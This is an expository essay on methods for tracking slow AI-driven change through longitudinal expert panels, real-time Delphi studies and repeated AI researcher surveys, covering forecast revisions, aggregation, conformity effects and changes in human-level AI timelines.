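# Longitudinal Expert Panels and Real-Time Delphi for Tracking Slow AI-Driven Change

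## What a long-running expert panel measures

A longitudinal expert panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions at intervals over years, with the membership kept as constant as possible. Each run of the questionnaire is called a wave. Economists have the longest experience with the design. *Surveys of Professionals* (Clements, Rich and Tracy, 2022) traces the US Survey of Professional Forecasters back to the last quarter of 1968, and its counterpart at the European Central Bank to 1999. In both surveys, a few dozen forecasters respond every quarter, and each person's answers are published under a number instead of a name, so anyone can follow the same forecaster over time. The first continuous panel on artificial intelligence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in June 2025.

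Most forecasting questions concern an event, such as whether a bill passes or a company ships a product on time, and anyone can check the outcome afterwards. Some of the changes people expect from AI are not single events. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In this scenario, firms and governments hand tasks to AI one after another because it does them better or more cheaply, and institutions that no longer need human work have less reason to serve human interests. Labor's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI took over more and more of the work, that share would drift toward zero, but people might keep getting richer for a long time through capital ownership or state transfers, and strong growth could mask the shift. A forecaster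 could not name a day on which the loss of influence occurred.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Whether the drift is happening is partly an empirical question. An indicator of it would have to move early and in small steps, stay comparable for a decade or more, and separate AI that makes people more effective from AI that replaces their influence. Kulveit and colleagues list that last distinction as an open research question. They suggest measuring AI's share of GDP as a category apart from labor and capital, or the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. They concede that no external reference point exists for many of the systems they care about.

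Where a statistic exists, organizers can ask a panel of experts to forecast its value at a stated date, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, and track how the forecast changes. Where no statistic exists, they can ask the experts for a judgment. In both cases, the panel records expert opinion about the world rather than measuring the world directly.

### Four designs

The simplest design is a one-off survey, which asks a sample of experts once. Researchers can compare the answers across experts and across target dates. For example, typical answers of 10% for 2027 and 18% for 2030 show an expected upward trend. But a single survey can't show how expectations change over time.

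In a repeated cross-section, researchers ask the same questions each time but draw a new sample of people, so they can compare groups across years but can't track how individuals change. Hillygus and Snell (2015), in *Longitudinal Surveys*, give the example of election polls. Separate polls typically find about 5% of voters undecided at any point in a campaign, which could suggest that the same few people stay undecided throughout. Interviews with the same voters over time show that it is not always the same 5%. Fresh samples do have the advantage of including newcomers to a population, who are numerous in a fast-growing field.

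Organizers of a longitudinal panel can compare matched panelists, the people who answered the same question in both waves. This shows who revised their answers and by how much, and it makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 200 experts answer in each wave, their answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the same people's answers in successive waves correlate at 0.8. With two independent samples of 200, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2 × 20² / 200), or 2 points. With the same 200 people in both waves, the standard error is √(2 × 20² × (1 − 0.8) / 200), or about 0.9 points. This added precision is a large part of the case for using a panel to track a change of a point or two a year.

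The Delphi method also asks the same people more than once, so readers easily confuse it with a panel. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the method as RAND, the American research institute, used it. Participants answer anonymously, receive a statistical summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds to produce a group score. A real-time Delphi replaces the rounds with a running display of the group's current answers. Opinions usually converge from round to round. This convergence happens within a single exercise and comes largely from participants reacting to one another, so it is not a trend in the world or in expert opinion about it. Repeating a Delphi with the same people some years later would make it a longitudinal panel as well. In practice, the label is used loosely. For example, *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, a 2024 reporting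 guideline, mentions a single-round expert survey that was called a Delphi study.

### Fixed targets and moving ones

A panel can repeat its wording exactly and still ask about something different each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes one question with a fixed end date and one with a moving end date, both from the same wave of the AI panel. The first, which panelists had also answered nine months earlier, was about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The second was about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. If the organizers repeated both every two years, the first question's end date would stay at 2040, while the second's would move two years later each time.

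| Year of asking | "By 2040" | "Over the next 20 years" |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2040, 14 years ahead | to 2046, 20 years ahead |
| 2028 | 2040, 12 years ahead | to 2048, 20 years ahead |
| 2030 | 2040, 10 years ahead | to 2050, 20 years ahead |

Answers to the 2040 question are fixed-event forecasts: the target stays the same while the date of asking moves. The 20-year question has a moving horizon. (Economists call the answers fixed-horizon forecasts, because the distance to the target never changes.)

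A revision is the change in a forecast of the same outcome between two waves, so only a fixed-event question yields one directly. Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, explains that because the outcome is the same each time, a change in a forecaster's number must reflect a change in expectation. That inference fails when the horizon moves. For example, an expert might believe in 2025 that AI will assist 18% of work hours in 2030 and 21% in 2031. Asked about "five years from now", she would answer 18% in 2025 and 21% in 2026 without having changed her mind.

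Write F(2025, 2030) for the forecast made in 2025 about 2030. The change in her answers to the moving question is then

F(2026, 2031) − F(2025, 2030) = [F(2026, 2031) − F(2025, 2031)] + [F(2025, 2031) − F(2025, 2030)].

The first bracket is a true revision, which is zero in her case, and the second is the slope of the path she already expected. A slow change that experts foresee will therefore appear in a moving-horizon series as steadily rising answers, which readers may mistake for growing alarm. Organizers could subtract the slope only if they had asked about 2031 in the first wave.

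Fixed-event questions have drawbacks too. The forecast horizon shrinks as the target date approaches, and by December forecasters know most of what there is to know about the current calendar year. Yetman warns that this makes their level of disagreement hard to compare across dates. If experts disagree less about 2030 in 2029 than they did in 2025, they may simply have less left to predict. Fixed-event questions also expire, so a long-running panel needs several target years at once.

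It is also unsafe to convert one kind of forecast into the other afterwards. Economists often estimate a 12-month forecast by averaging the forecasts for this calendar year and the next, with weights that shift as the year passes. Yetman tested this method on US inflation forecasts made since 1990, using forecasters who had given enough detail to calculate their actual 12-month forecasts. The estimates were off by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on average, around a tenth of the inflation rate.

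### From single answers to a panel's figure

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses three forms of question. For an event or a set of alternatives, experts give probabilities. For a quantity, they usually give their 25th, 50th (median) and 75th percentiles, which are the values they think the outcome has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. For some questions, they give only a single best estimate, such as the percentage of fellow panelists who will hold a certain view in 2030.

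The older economic surveys measure uncertainty differently, by having each forecaster spread 100% across a printed row of intervals. This works until forecasters expect outcomes outside the printed range. Clements and colleagues recount that in early 2009, forecasters of euro-area growth became so pessimistic that their probabilities were concentrated in the open-ended bottom interval, which made their uncertainty hard to calculate. Percentiles don't require preset intervals, which is an advantage when nobody knows the range in advance. A single best estimate gives no information about uncertainty, and unless the question specifies which is wanted, one forecaster may report a mean and another the most likely value.

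The consensus forecast is the mean or the median of the individual forecasts. If five experts answer 5, 9, 18, 30 and 80%, the median is 18% and the mean is 28.4%, because the 80% forecast pulls the mean up. Murphy and colleagues mostly report medians, noting that the simple median combines forecasts quite well. They use means when experts divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians need not add up to 100%. The median is less sensitive to extreme forecasts, but it can stay flat while experts on either side of it revise theirs considerably. If the two highest forecasts in the example rise to 50 and 95%, the mean rises by seven points and the median does not move.

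Any consensus forecast has two kinds of spread behind it. Disagreement is the distance between experts' central forecasts, and uncertainty is the width of the range each expert gives. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, compared with an estimate of about 4% for late 2024. Experts disagreed, with a quarter putting their own median at 9% or lower and a quarter at 30% or higher. Individual experts were also uncertain, with a typical 25th-to-75th percentile range of 9% to 28%.

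The similarity of those ranges is a coincidence of this question. A panel could consist of confident people who contradict one another, or of people who all say 18% and would not be surprised by 5 or 50. If one pools everybody's probabilities into a single distribution, the two kinds of spread add up exactly:

variance of the pooled distribution = average variance within experts + variance between experts' central forecasts.

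For work hours in 2030, Murphy and colleagues attribute 53% of the pooled variance to experts' own uncertainty and 47% to disagreement between them. For 2025, then only months away, the total variance was much smaller, and uncertainty accounted for 65% of it. These shares come from fitting a curve through three percentiles, so they depend on an assumption about the tails. Uncertainty and disagreement can change separately over the years. Evidence may settle a dispute between experts and still leave all of them unsure. That would narrow the pooled spread, but so would a rise in everyone's confidence, and someone watching only the spread could not tell which had happened.

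### Why the figure moves

Yetman's inference, that a changed forecast means a changed expectation, holds for one person answering one stable question. A panel's consensus can move for other reasons. Between two waves,

observed change = changed judgment + changed membership + effects of being asked before + changed meaning of the question + sampling noise.

- Changed judgment is the part that arises because experts have learned something, or thought again, and now expect a different outcome.
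- Changed membership produces a composition effect: the average moves because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.
- Effects of being asked before include panel conditioning in general, and in particular self-anchoring, where an expert stays too close to her own earlier answer although new evidence calls for a larger change.
- The meaning of a question changes when the organizers edit it, or when the wording stays the same and experts come to understand something else by a term such as "AI-assisted".
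- Sampling noise is the play of chance in who happened to be in the sample and in what number each of them happened to type that day.

A panel's organizers want to measure only changes in the experts' judgment. The difference between two averages combines five effects, including changed judgment, and the averages alone can't separate them. These effects may offset each other, so an unchanged average doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same.

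A panel's average can change when its membership changes, even if nobody revises a forecast. If ten experts average 18% and the two lowest, who both said 4%, drop out, the remaining eight average 21.5%. For this reason, Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011), in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts*, object to the usual practice of reading trends from the average of a changing panel. They recommend following individuals or, where a single trend line is wanted, a sub-panel with fixed membership. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, use a different method because a complete fixed group is rarely available in surveys where people skip rounds and come back. They estimate what each absent forecaster would probably say and update that estimate from the answers of those who did respond.

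Restricting the comparison to matched panelists removes the composition effect, but the people who stay may differ from those who left. They also have the most practice at answering, so they are the most exposed to conditioning, any effect of repeated questioning on answers. Organizers can recruit a refreshment sample, new panelists who replace those who left, and compare newcomers with veterans. Hillygus and Snell caution that even with this comparison, it is hard to separate conditioning from attrition, the loss of panelists between waves, because the veterans have answered before and are also the kind of people who stay.

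## Real-time Delphi: Gordon's design and the experiments that tested it

The breakdown above assumes that panelists answer separately, but Delphi participants react to one another. Anyone using a real-time Delphi to track slow change therefore needs to know how much its running display affects participants' answers.

### From RAND to a questionnaire without rounds

Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at RAND developed the Delphi method around 1960 as a substitute for meetings of experts. Gordon explains in *The Delphi Method* that the loudest person in a meeting can prevail over the one with the soundest argument, and that people hesitate to abandon an opinion they have stated in front of their peers. The RAND researchers therefore kept participants anonymous and sent the reasons for extreme answers back to the whole group.

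Theodore Gordon and Helmer published the first Delphi study in 1964. Its 82 panelists, including the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, forecast scientific and technical breakthroughs to 2000 and beyond. By Gordon's own quick count, they were right about oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation, but wrong about fusion power, a manned landing on Mars and a world population below six billion in 2000.

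Gordon illustrates the classic procedure with the Mars question. In the first questionnaire, each expert gives a date for the landing. The second shows everyone the range of dates and asks the experts with the earliest and latest dates to reconsider or explain their answers. The third presents their reasons and invites rebuttals, and the fourth asks for a final date. A round easily takes three weeks, and a three-round study takes at least three to four months.

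Participants also drop out between rounds. In a 1993 study of population and the environment that Gordon describes, the organizers sent out 76 questionnaires and received 42 replies. Only 25 of those 42 answered the second round. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, advises against too many rounds for this reason and says two or three are usually enough.

Murray Turoff had experimented with linking experts by computer in the early 1970s, but real-time Delphi grew out of a 2004 grant from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The grant went to Articulate Software, a small company in San Francisco, to find a faster way of collecting judgments in tactical situations. Adam Pease, who ran the company, worked on the design with Gordon, and they published it in 2006 in *RT Delphi*. It dropped the rounds used in earlier Delphi studies. Their example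 was ranking strategies against terrorist acts by a single deranged individual. They thought a small group with laptops in one room might finish such an exercise in about 20 minutes. The original purpose did not require keeping the same questions open for years.

### What a participant sees

A participant opens a questionnaire in her browser and enters an answer. The software recalculates the group's figures and shows them to her, along with the reasons other participants gave. She can change her answer then, or an hour or a week later. When she returns, she sees her earlier answers beside the group's current ones.

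EUSurvey's *Online Delphi Survey*, the user guide to the European Commission's survey tool, describes one current version of real-time Delphi. By default, participants can't see anyone else's answer to a question until they have answered it themselves. The organizers can also keep the results hidden until a minimum number of people have responded. For numerical questions, they can set a maximum distance from the median. Anyone whose answer is at least that far away sees a red warning icon and a request to change the answer or explain it. The warning disappears when the participant moves to the median or writes an explanation.

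Suppose five experts forecast the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. The organizers hide the results until three experts have answered and set the maximum distance at 10 percentage points.

| Day | What happens | Answers on record (%) | Displayed median | Who gets a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A answers 10 | 10 | hidden | nobody |
| 2 | B answers 15 | 10, 15 | hidden | nobody |
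| 3 | C answers 20 | 10, 15, 20 | 15 | nobody |
| 5 | D answers 40 | 10, 15, 20, 40 | 17.5 | D, who writes a reason |
| 8 | E answers 30 | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 | 20 | E, and also A |
| 8 | E changes to 20 | 10, 15, 20, 20, 40 | 20 | A |
| 12 | A returns and changes to 18 | 15, 18, 20, 20, 40 | 20 | nobody |

D argues that suppliers are building AI into office software people already use, so AI use will spread without anyone deciding to adopt it. While A was away, the median rose from 15 to 20, which made her answer an outlier. When she returns, she reads D's argument, finds it convincing and raises her forecast. E has no strong view and doesn't want to write a paragraph, so he moves to the median.

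The median of the five answers is 20% at the end, as it was at the start, but the middle half of the answers has narrowed from 15–30% to 18–20%, so the group now looks close to agreement. One of the two changes came from an argument and the other from a wish to be finished, but you can't tell which is which from the numbers. Gordon concedes that people without strong opinions may switch positions rather than write out their reasons.

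The choice of display also matters. One option in Gordon's version sorts the answers into five bands of equal width. In his sample display of 60 answers, the average is 46.58, and the bands from lowest to highest contain 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers. A participant who saw only the average could take it for a common view, although the answers are spread almost evenly over four of the five bands. Aengenheyster, Cuhls and colleagues (2017) compared the available software in *Real-Time Delphi in practice* and found that the tools varied widely in what they could do. They think a study's success depends largely on the choice of tool.

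The administrator of a real-time study decides when it closes. Some set a deadline in advance, and others stop when they are satisfied with the number and quality of the answers. Stopping at will is convenient when the study informs a single decision, but it would be a mistake in a series meant to show change, because organizers who stop once the answers have settled will find settled answers every time.

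Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, reports one of the first applications of real-time Delphi. The Millennium Project, an international futures research network that Gordon co-founded, asked participants to judge developments that might go into its global energy scenarios. Gordon found the results comparable in richness to those of the slower conventional method. He was assessing his own design, however, and his comparison did not cover whether the forecasts came true.

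The Millennium Project has since used the method on AI. Its *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on a questionnaire, open from November 15 to December 31, 2023, about how to regulate AI that can handle novel problems as well as humans or better. Of the 338 people who signed in, 229 answered at least one question, giving 2,109 answers in numbers or text, for an average of about nine each. Of those who rated an off switch for systems that violate their operating rules, 70% gave it a 9 or 10. Views on institutions stayed divided, even though participants could see one another's answers for six weeks. Among five models of global governance, 51% of participants rated the most popular high or very high in effectiveness, and 41% gave the least popular that rating.

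### Comparisons with round-based Delphi

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011), in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, used data from both real-time and conventional studies to check whether the new procedure changes the results. They examined three effects:

- The feedback effect is how far participants correct their answers toward the group's after seeing them.
- The iteration effect is how the answers converge as people return to the questions, in rounds or whenever they like.
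- The initial condition effect is a difference between early and late participants, who see different displays.

They found no significant differences between the two formats and concluded that the change in procedure had not affected the final results. They also attributed lower dropout to the real-time format.

Quirke, Healy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus* that the comparison had a weak design. Participants were not randomly assigned to a format, and the surveys ran at different times with people from different countries. Any of these factors could have created or hidden a difference between the formats. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two methods are equivalent.

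The same group then ran a randomized trial, reported in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023). They recruited parents, healthcare providers and researchers with experience of neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborns, to decide which outcomes every clinical trial of a treatment should measure. Participants rated 92 possible outcomes, such as seizures or length of hospital stay, on a scale from 1 to 9. Half did so in three rounds and half in a real-time Delphi, where they first rated an outcome without seeing the other ratings. The page then refreshed to show bar charts of how each stakeholder group had rated it, and participants could change their own rating.

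| | Real-time | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 111 | 111 |
| Completed the study | 92 (83%) | 60 (54%) |
| Weeks open, including recruitment | 14 | 20 |
| Outcomes that qualified for inclusion | 65 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of ratings, first to final | 1.92 to 1.87 | 2.17 to 2.08 |

The difference in completion looks like a strong argument for real-time Delphi, but most of it comes from what each format demanded. In the three-round version, 94 people (85%) finished the first round, about the same proportion as completed the real-time study. The loss came later, when 72 finished the second round and 60 the third. Real-time participants got their feedback immediately after each rating and could reconsider on the spot. The trial therefore shows that people are more likely to complete a task that doesn't require them to wait for the next round. It doesn't show that a real-time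 format keeps them coming back over a long period, which is what a panel needs. (Losses over years have different causes, and a later section covers them.)

The real-time and three-round groups put 67 of the 92 outcomes in the same category (include, exclude or undecided). For the other 25, one group reached a verdict and the other was undecided, so no outcome was included by one group and excluded by the other. In 23 of those 25 cases, the real-time group was more favorable to including the outcome. Chance could explain some of this, since a few generous raters in one group would raise the ratings of many outcomes at once. Dropout could also explain it, because the final three-round ratings came only from the 60 people who had stayed. Either way, two random halves of the same pool of people produced noticeably different lists, and an organizer who changed formats between waves could easily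 mistake such a difference for a trend.

Most people didn't revise much. One real-time participant returned 29 times, but 85.9% of the ratings from people who joined after the first 17 never changed. Quirke and colleagues conclude that the real-time format still produced greater convergence, because those who did change a rating changed it a lot. Among the changed ratings, the standard deviation fell from 2.07 to 1.68.

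That conclusion seems too strong. Across all ratings, the spread fell slightly less in the real-time group than in the three-round group, and the real-time decline was not statistically significant. The comparison of how far people moved is also doubtful. The standard deviation of changes in the three-round group is reported as 0.82 both for everyone and for only those who changed their ratings, while the real-time figure rises from 0.72 to 2.15 under the same restriction. The second three-round figure apparently still includes all the ratings that stayed the same. In a direct test of the feedback effect, real-time participants corrected toward the group by about 0.05 points less on the nine-point scale, a difference Quirke and colleagues call trivial.

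Among participants in the trial who changed a rating, the first to join moved about 78% of the way from their initial rating to the group's final average, while the last to join moved all the way. Late entrants saw a display that was already close to its final state, so this difference would be expected if people who revise tend to move to whatever the screen shows. The first 17 participants had also answered before there was any feedback, and had to come back later to see it.

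Steiner discussed this problem in May 2026 in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, which introduces Durvey, a platform he helped develop. He acknowledges that each expert responds to slightly different group data depending on when she enters. If the five experts in the example had arrived in the opposite order, the first median displayed would have been 30% instead of 15%. C, whose 20% drew no warning, would have had to defend it as unusually low.

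Organizers can reduce the problem by collecting some answers before they show any. Durvey has an optional opening phase for this, and Quirke and colleagues used their first 17 participants in the same way. *Surgical Handover Core Outcome Measures (SH-CORE)*, a 2024 study protocol, requires answers from at least five people in each of three groups before the survey opens to everyone else. Later entrants therefore don't see a display with only two or three opinions, but they still don't all see the same information, and early respondents still influence them.

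### What convergence is evidence of

Critics of Delphi have long argued that the agreement it produces comes from social pressure. Gordon quotes a 1991 review by Fred Woudenberg, who found Delphi no more accurate than other methods and attributed consensus to pressure on participants with extreme opinions. Anonymity keeps loud participants from dominating and spares people the embarrassment of backing down in public, but participants still know when they are in the minority. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, a 2026 article on surveys and Delphi studies, warns that knowing which way the majority leans can push even anonymous panelists toward consensus and suppress legitimate dissent.

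A simple model shows what such pressure would do to a panel's figures. Suppose that each time an expert sees the median, she moves some fraction *w* of the way toward it and also responds to any new argument:

new answer = old answer + *w* × (displayed median − old answer) + response to new arguments.

If there are no new arguments and *w* = 0.2, one look at the median of 18% changes the previous section's five forecasts from 5, 9, 18, 30 and 80% to 7.6, 10.8, 18, 27.6 and 67.6%. The distance between the highest and the lowest shrinks by a fifth. The median stays the same, but the mean falls from 28.4 to 26.3%, although nobody has learned anything about AI. If the experts looked once a quarter and reacted the same way each time, the spread after ten quarters would be about a tenth of its original size (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). A reader would think the experts were steadily making up their minds, even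 though they still disagreed as much as before and the figures had just stopped showing it.

Defenders of the method can reply that participants see reasons as well as numbers, and a reason can contain a fact or an argument that the reader didn't have. In the example, A changed her forecast because D knew something about office software, and it would be odd to call that conformity. Gordon, too, considers the reasons the more useful product. Many investigators now care less about consensus than about learning exactly why experts disagree.

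The median can also be informative to an expert. If she learns that forty equally qualified people gave much lower answers, she has some reason to doubt her own, and it may be rational to move toward theirs. But the organizers already had those forty answers, so when she revises hers they learn only how much weight she gives her colleagues, and nothing more about work hours in 2030. If the experts merely average one another's opinions, their final answers contain no more evidence about the world than their first ones did.

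Reasons are different because the first round of numbers didn't contain them. Before D shared the observation, the other panelists might not have known about it. Once it has spread, the group's forecast reflects it. So a revision in a real-time Delphi can carry evidence about the world, but convergence alone can't show that it does, because both explanations predict convergence.

The randomized trial can't settle which explanation is right, because its participants exchanged hardly any reasons. Quirke and colleagues had planned to let people explain ratings six or more points away from the group's, but dropped the plan because the consensus kept shifting. Participants mainly saw bar charts of one another's ratings. Both halves of the trial also received feedback, so no group re-rated the outcomes without it. Such a group is necessary because some convergence would occur even without feedback.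 Someone who gives an extreme rating by mistake or on a whim will probably give a more ordinary one the next time.

Organizers could separate the two influences by showing some experts the median forecast, others the reasons, a third group both and a fourth neither. If experts who saw only the reasons moved as far as those who saw both, the defenders would have a good case. In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016) similarly varied the source of feedback in three Delphi surveys. Some participants saw ratings only from their own stakeholder group, while others saw ratings from several groups.

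Even without an experiment, a log of every change would help show whether panelists are merely conforming. Conformity is a poor explanation for a forecast that moves away from the displayed median, or for a shift by the whole group, including those already at the center, soon after someone posts a new argument. An outlier's unexplained move toward the median is weak evidence either way.

### From weeks to years

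The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* describes real-time Delphis as surveys that stay open for weeks. Nobody seems to have published one that stayed open on the same questions for years. The closest proposal is from Quirke and colleagues, who suggest that researchers could use the method to review existing lists of trial outcomes, many of which are at least five years old. Such a review would be a new survey, more like a second wave than a single continuous one.

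Old answers stay on record until someone changes them, which hardly matters over six weeks but would become a problem if a real-time Delphi stayed open much longer. Suppose 100 experts have an average forecast of 18%. Over the next year, all of them come to believe 28%, but only 20 log in and enter the new figure. The displayed average will then be 20%, so a change of ten points will look like a change of two. The 20 who returned will also see a group that seems to disagree with them, and some may move back toward the old average, so the display would slow the change it was meant to track.

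The obvious remedy is to put an expiry date on every answer and ask people to confirm or replace it, for example every six months. This would in effect bring back rounds, or waves, with the option of extra updates between them. Those updates could still be useful after a sudden event, but organizers would have to keep them out of the main series because they would come from whoever happened to be paying attention.

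The reasons experts give would need dates too. An argument from 2025 about what AI systems can't do may be false by 2027, and a newcomer who finds it at the top of a long list can't tell whether its author still believes it. Organizers would also have to save what each expert saw when answering. Without that record, later analysts couldn't estimate how much the display influenced the answers.

Existing software doesn't necessarily preserve such things. When a participant removes an answer in EUSurvey, the software also deletes her explanation and the comments on it. If the survey is open to the public, she can return to her answers only through a personal link, which many people would lose in three years. The data may also have to move between platforms. The Millennium Project has moved from Gordon's original website to the Global Futures Intelligence System, then to HalnyX and now to HalnyX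 2.0. A decade-long series would have to keep every identity and time stamp intact through several such moves.

Panels such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoid most of this by collecting forecasts without discussion among the experts. This removes the chance that one expert's knowledge will improve another's forecast, but the spread of answers still reflects how far the experts disagree, and changes in the answers don't come from a running display. These panels are therefore better suited than real-time Delphi to tracking change. Gordon warns that Delphi results don't predict how even a different Delphi panel would respond, which makes them a poor basis for a trend that must continue after the first participants leave.

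Collecting answers separately doesn't guarantee that they're independent, though, because organizers publish their results and panelists may have read the previous median before the second wave. This feedback arrives months later and reaches only those who look for it, but it could influence answers in the same way.

A panel could still let experts exchange reasons without spoiling its main series. Each expert would first give a forecast without seeing anyone else's, as in the randomized trial, and the trend would use only that forecast. Experts would then see the group's reasons and could enter a second forecast, which the organizers would store separately. They would remember some of those reasons in the next wave, so their first forecasts would no longer be fully independent. To measure that influence, the organizers could withhold the group's responses from a randomly chosen half of the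 panel in every wave. If both halves' forecasts changed in the same way over the years, the exchange of reasons could not explain the trend.

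## Repeated surveys of fresh samples: AI researchers since 2016

The longest series of expert forecasts about AI comes from a repeated cross-section. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each wave goes to a new set of people. Unlike participants in a real-time Delphi, respondents do not see each other's forecasts. The questions have hardly changed; AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions only minor edits to task descriptions and a few additions.

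### Who answered

The organizers invite researchers who recently published at a leading AI venue. In 2016 and 2022 they used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2022 they wrote to a random half of the people who had published there the year before. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and tried to reach everyone who had recently published in these venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that they collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They offered $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes, because paid invitees in a pilot had responded much more often than unpaid ones. 2,778 people answered, or 15% of those with working addresses.

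The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts, which also notes that a similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of only 4%. A low response rate distorts a trend less than it distorts a single result. If the same kinds of people ignore the invitation every time, every wave has the same bias, and subtracting one wave from another removes it. The trend is distorted only if the kinds of people who ignore the invitation change.

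Another 1,580 researchers took part in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The headline of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecasts moved earlier again but doesn't show by how much.

All these forecasts are now a record of what researchers believed at the time, and that record can still be good when the beliefs were wrong. In 2023, for instance, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics within 27 years, and it did so in about three. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts generally expected slower progress than occurred.

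### Two definitions, decades apart

The organizers ask about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor means that, for every *occupation*, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. For both, the organizers ask respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

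| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents to the survey | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Venues sampled | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Machine intelligence: 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Machine intelligence: 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Number who answered | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Automation of labor: 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Automation of labor: 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
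| Number who answered | 97 | 202 | 774 |

The 50% years for machines doing every task and for machines doing every occupation are 77 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. These gaps are puzzling because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The organizers send each question to a random subset of respondents, so optimists are unlikely to have received one question and pessimists the other in all three waves.

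The gap also appears in the raw answers from 2023, which Adamczewski (2024) tabulates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* When the organizers asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance, the median answer was 20 years for machine intelligence and 70 for automation of labor. When they asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for machine intelligence and 2% for automation of labor.

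Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they list some candidates. One is a difference in the instructions. Only the machine-intelligence question tells people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps those who answered the other question were allowing for wars or collapses. The raw answers make it possible to check how much disruption they would have to expect. If the two milestones are really the same event, then

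P(milestone within 20 years) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(milestone within 20 years, given no disruption).

With 2% on the left and 30% as the last term, the chance of no disruption can't be above about 7%. So the typical researcher would have to be at least 93% sure that something will badly disrupt science within 20 years. Medians from different groups don't strictly combine like this, but the averages (12% and 35%) still imply about a 65% chance of disruption. I would be surprised if many AI researchers believed that, so this is at most a small part of the explanation.

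The order of the questions may also explain the difference. Before the question about full automation of labor, respondents estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. (In 2023 the most popular category was computing and mathematics, with 91 mentions.) Naming that occupation gives them a concrete obstacle to think about, which the phrase "every task" may not. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" and mental work when they read "task", or they may forecast adoption despite the instruction. Question order seems the most likely of these explanations, and it would be easy to test if the organizers asked a random half of respondents about full automation first and the specific jobs afterwards.

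Whatever the cause, neither date alone shows when AI researchers expected human-level AI. Comparisons over time are more reliable if the wording shifts answers by about the same amount in every wave, but it may not. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for machine intelligence moved one year earlier, while the date for automation of labor moved 26 years later. The 26-year shift could be mostly noise, since there were 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

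### From 2060 to 2047

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimate how many years it will take for the chance of machine intelligence to reach 10, 50 and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of it within 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, average the curves and read off the year in which the average reaches 50%.

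This 50% year for machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. The difference is best read as no change, because small corrections to the code and data cleaning later moved the 2022 figure by a year, from 2059 to 2060. Within fourteen months of the 2022 survey, the 50% year fell to 2047.

Sampling noise can't explain a drop of that size. Grace and colleagues compared the two waves using a test that excludes the most extreme answers, and found a difference of 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). For automation of labor, the difference was 37.5 years (confidence interval 13 to 62).

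In the aggregate forecasts, the waits for machine intelligence and for automation of labor, both counted from 2023, fell by about a third. The first shrank from 37 years to 24, and the second from 141 years to 93. The automation date moved by more years, 48 compared with 13, but it started much further away.

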